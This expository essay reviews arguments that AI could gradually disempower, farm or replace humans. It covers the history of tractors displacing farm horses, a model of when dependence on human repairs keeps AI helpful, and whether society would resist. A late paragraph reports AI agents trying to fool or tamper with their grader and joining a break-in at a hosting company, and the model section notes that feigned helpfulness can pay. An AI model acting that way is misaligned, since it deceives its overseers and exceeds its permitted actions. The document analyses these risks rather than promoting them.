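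*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an earlier paper by Hendrycks, argues that evolution is certain once the basic conditions hold, so the only open question is how strong the pressure will be. Its strength matters because weak pressure leaves companies room to choose a safer model that earns slightly less. The paper also says that people can escape the Darwinian logic by cooperating. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks there are "very easy things industry can do" to ease the race.

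### Institutions that need people

The third step contains two claims. The first is that more capable software optimises harder. This has some support, since recommenders that plan ahead got more engagement in simulations and in some working products. The second is that AI will make people less necessary, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

One argument is that economies and states serve people fairly well because they cannot function without them. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. States need police who obey orders, even under a dictator. They also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

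If AI did most of this work more cheaply, a company or state that kept using people would fall behind those that didn't. People would lose wages first, and with them much of their power as customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. It could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use those resources more profitably.

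In the worse case, they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison fits people's loss of control, but a farmer feeds cattle for their beef. The people in this forecast produce nothing the economy needs, so it isn't clear why anyone would keep feeding them.

Kulveit and colleagues' best existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again. So institutions can keep serving people who produce little, at least while those people can vote and others care about them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still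 needs, and that no country has yet tried to do without workers and soldiers.

### Farmed, then replaced

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill us all. An online supplement to the book, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, discusses farming directly. It answers people who hope that an AI would keep humans around because it valued something they supply. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, believed that an AI that valued simple explanations would love people because they are good at finding them. Elon Musk's company xAI has placed similar hopes in an AI that cares about truth.

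Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI that loves symmetry might keep people because they are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels. They argue that it could rearrange people's atoms into far more symmetrical things, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.

Even if the AI's idea of symmetry did favour human bodies, the people now alive would not be the best specimens, so it would clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander about, since it could house many more of them in a small space. Farmers have treated chickens in a similar way. Nobody had a more efficient way to make eggs than a hen, so businesses that cared mainly about the number of eggs kept hens, but in miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Farmers also bred hens that lay faster, and meat birds with breasts so heavy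 that some cannot walk.

An AI that was better than people at assembling molecules would not farm them for long, because it would eventually find a more efficient source of whatever they produced. Companies are already trying to make beef without cows, which use a great deal of land, and there would be far fewer cows if people were better at assembling molecules.

Hens have had some relief because some humans care about hens as well as cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about us directly, at least a little, for us to live well. A love of truth or beauty would not be enough, because keeping people happy and free is rarely the most efficient way to get anything else.

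The reasoning about efficiency is sound, and Lusk and Norwood's imaginary egg barn illustrates it with numbers. But it assumes that the AI pursues its preference without limit and has as much power over people as a farmer has over hens. If the AI had to buy what it wanted from people who could refuse, it would have to offer them something. We can use the argument to predict how an all-powerful keeper that doesn't care about us would treat us, but not to judge how likely such a keeper is.

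In a milder version of this scenario, employers and governments take the place of the AI. They have some reasons to look after people and others to exploit them for their productivity. Once AI can do intellectual work, it may replace office workers much as plant-based meat could replace chickens. This might be good for chickens, since those that never hatch cannot suffer, but office workers already exist and need an income.

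On these assumptions, AI is therefore unlikely to farm humans permanently. An AI strong enough to confine everyone for their labour could probably find a better source of labour. Similarly, the machines in the film *The Matrix* use people as batteries, but a power station would work better.

### What happened to the horses

Farm horses are a precedent because farmers kept them for pulling power, which tractors then supplied more cheaply. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces the change in the United States, where the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The animal counts below for 1920 to 1950 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, and the other figures come from Olmstead and Rhode.

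| Year | Horses and mules on farms (million) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 | 97% |

By the 1954 farm census there were about 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

For a long time farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules for other jobs. Many studies found little difference in cost between tractors and animals, although one from the South in 1943 found that a tractor could halve the operating cost of some tasks. Olmstead and Rhode point out that the tractor affected the prices of horses and feed. If it made them cheaper, horses could compete for longer, as a worker can by accepting lower pay. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms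 that still worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

Horses lost their place on American farms even as the farms' total pulling power grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960. Each horse needed about three acres of crops a year, whether or not it worked. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could similarly lose land and energy to AI during a boom.

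Few owners were grateful enough to keep animals they no longer needed. Csorba reports that in 1940 slaughterhouses turned 6 per cent of the horses and mules leaving farms into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. In 1956 the share was 49 per cent.

Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, about a fifth as many as its farms alone had in 1918, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. These horses exist because people like them, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that caring about an animal directly can protect it after it stops being useful.

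The tractors also displaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers a year. Those workers were not slaughtered as the horses were. Many of them or their children could find jobs in towns, and all had legal rights that no horse had. People who expect AI to repeat the history of the horse think the jobs mattered more than the rights, and that this time there may be no other work to move to. If the rights mattered more, people who lost their economic use could still be safe as long as they kept their rights.

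### What AI still gets from people

For now AI systems, and the companies that run them, depend on people in at least five ways:

| What people supply | How AI depends on it now | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models learn from what people write, choose and correct | Practice material that software can produce and mark itself |
| Judgement | People rate answers and decide which models to release | AI systems that rate other AI systems well enough |
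| Money | Customers and investors pay for chips and electricity | People losing their incomes, or AI companies selling mainly to one another |
| Legal standing | People and their companies own the hardware, sign contracts and answer in court | A change in the law, or a state that ignores it |
| Physical work | People build and repair data centres and power stations | Robots that do it more cheaply |

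People's data and judgement are already less necessary in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They should remain necessary for longer where the question is what people like, since only people can settle that. But that information is useful to an AI system only while someone wants to please people or sell them something. People will probably be needed for physical work longer than for office work, though not indefinitely.

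Unlike the rest, legal standing doesn't depend on being good at anything, so even a two-year-old can inherit a house. If people own the machines, they can live on the income without working, and better machines don't weaken their claim. Politics could weaken it, though, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated police force and laws too complicated for people to follow would make that easier.

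### Can dependence protect people?

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals", but the egg industry depends entirely on hens and does not treat them kindly.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when Butler's suggestion would hold. In its model, many copies of an AI system share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. Helping people uses some of a copy's resources, so helpful copies multiply more slowly. But people choose which copies to restore after a failure, and if they favour the helpful ones, a family of AI systems that helps some of the time can outgrow one that never helps.

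If people offer only repairs, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and use.
- c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is how accurately people direct their repairs. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s.
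- a/h is the AI's ability to repair itself, divided by people's ability to repair it.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for repairs that go to selfish copies by mistake, and the third for repairs the AI can do alone. A result below zero means no help at all. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI's self-repair relative to people's (a/h) | Helpful share |
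|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the AI has already stopped helping people, though it is still only half as good as they are at repairs. This also explains why Butler's reasoning fails for hens, which cannot give their eggs to kind farmers and withhold them from cruel ones.

Some help may not be enough for people to survive. In one set of simulations, people needed a helpful share of at least 32 per cent once AI became very abundant. Lo and Zhao ran these simulations 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures, and people prevailed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs. If the AI cannot repair itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero, because as the population falls, too few people are left to repair it.

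People may also stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort while everyone enjoys the benefit, so those who skip it do better. When inspectors make mistakes, punishing selfish systems heavily also penalizes some honest ones, and pretending to be helpful can become the better strategy.

The model depends on strong assumptions. It has only two kinds of behaviour, and copies choose between them independently. Lo and Zhao assume how each kind affects human population growth, and they offer their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The biggest limitation for the livestock comparison is that the model measures how many people there are but not how they live. If population size were the only measure, broiler chickens would count as having benefited greatly from their dependence on humans.

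### Does AI want anything from us?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the idea of an AI keeper. He argues that goals come from the need to stay alive. Animals have to find food and avoid danger, and evolution has given them hunger, fear and disgust so that they act before it is too late. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces answers for people, takes its goals from their prompts and picks up human values from the text it learns from. He concludes that it has no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

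He also doubts that the single-minded maximiser in arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's could exist. A real decision involves so many interacting considerations that no physical computer could score every possible outcome. An intelligent system needs human-like values to tell it what is relevant, so it could not be brilliant at everything while caring only about symmetry.

If Heylighen is right, the AI will not be the keeper, but the company that owns it still could be. A ranking model also has no drive to survive, yet it keeps people scrolling because its owner trains it to. It doesn't need a complete account of value to do this, since a crude score based on likes and comments works well enough. Taking goals from users' prompts also protects them less than it might seem, because a chatbot trained to please may learn to flatter.

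Recent AI agents have also done things that no user asked for. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that an AI system can pursue a score in harmful ways without any of the drives that Heylighen says it lacks. It is poor evidence of a will to live, since the agents may only have been pursuing a good grade.

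### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of gradual disaster, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that doesn't seriously resist. He argues that in these forecasts each loss of influence leads to the next, and nothing counteracts it. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, decided whether to use them, organised for and against them, and sometimes changed their course.

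Jedlička expects the reaction to begin before the most capable systems arrive. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if the bank was sound. Similarly, people who believe AI is about to make them useless may strike, vote or riot while they are still needed. He calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity. It could slow AI down or reverse its spread, but he doesn't promise it would turn out well.

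The response to platforms gives him some support, since juries, regulators and parliaments have all acted against them. But they acted slowly. The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts came 22 years after Facebook opened in 2004. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice what was happening or coordinate to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Protest might also become less effective as states depend less on people's cooperation. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People who organised while they were still needed could use that bargaining power to secure longer-lasting protections, such as ownership and legal rights.
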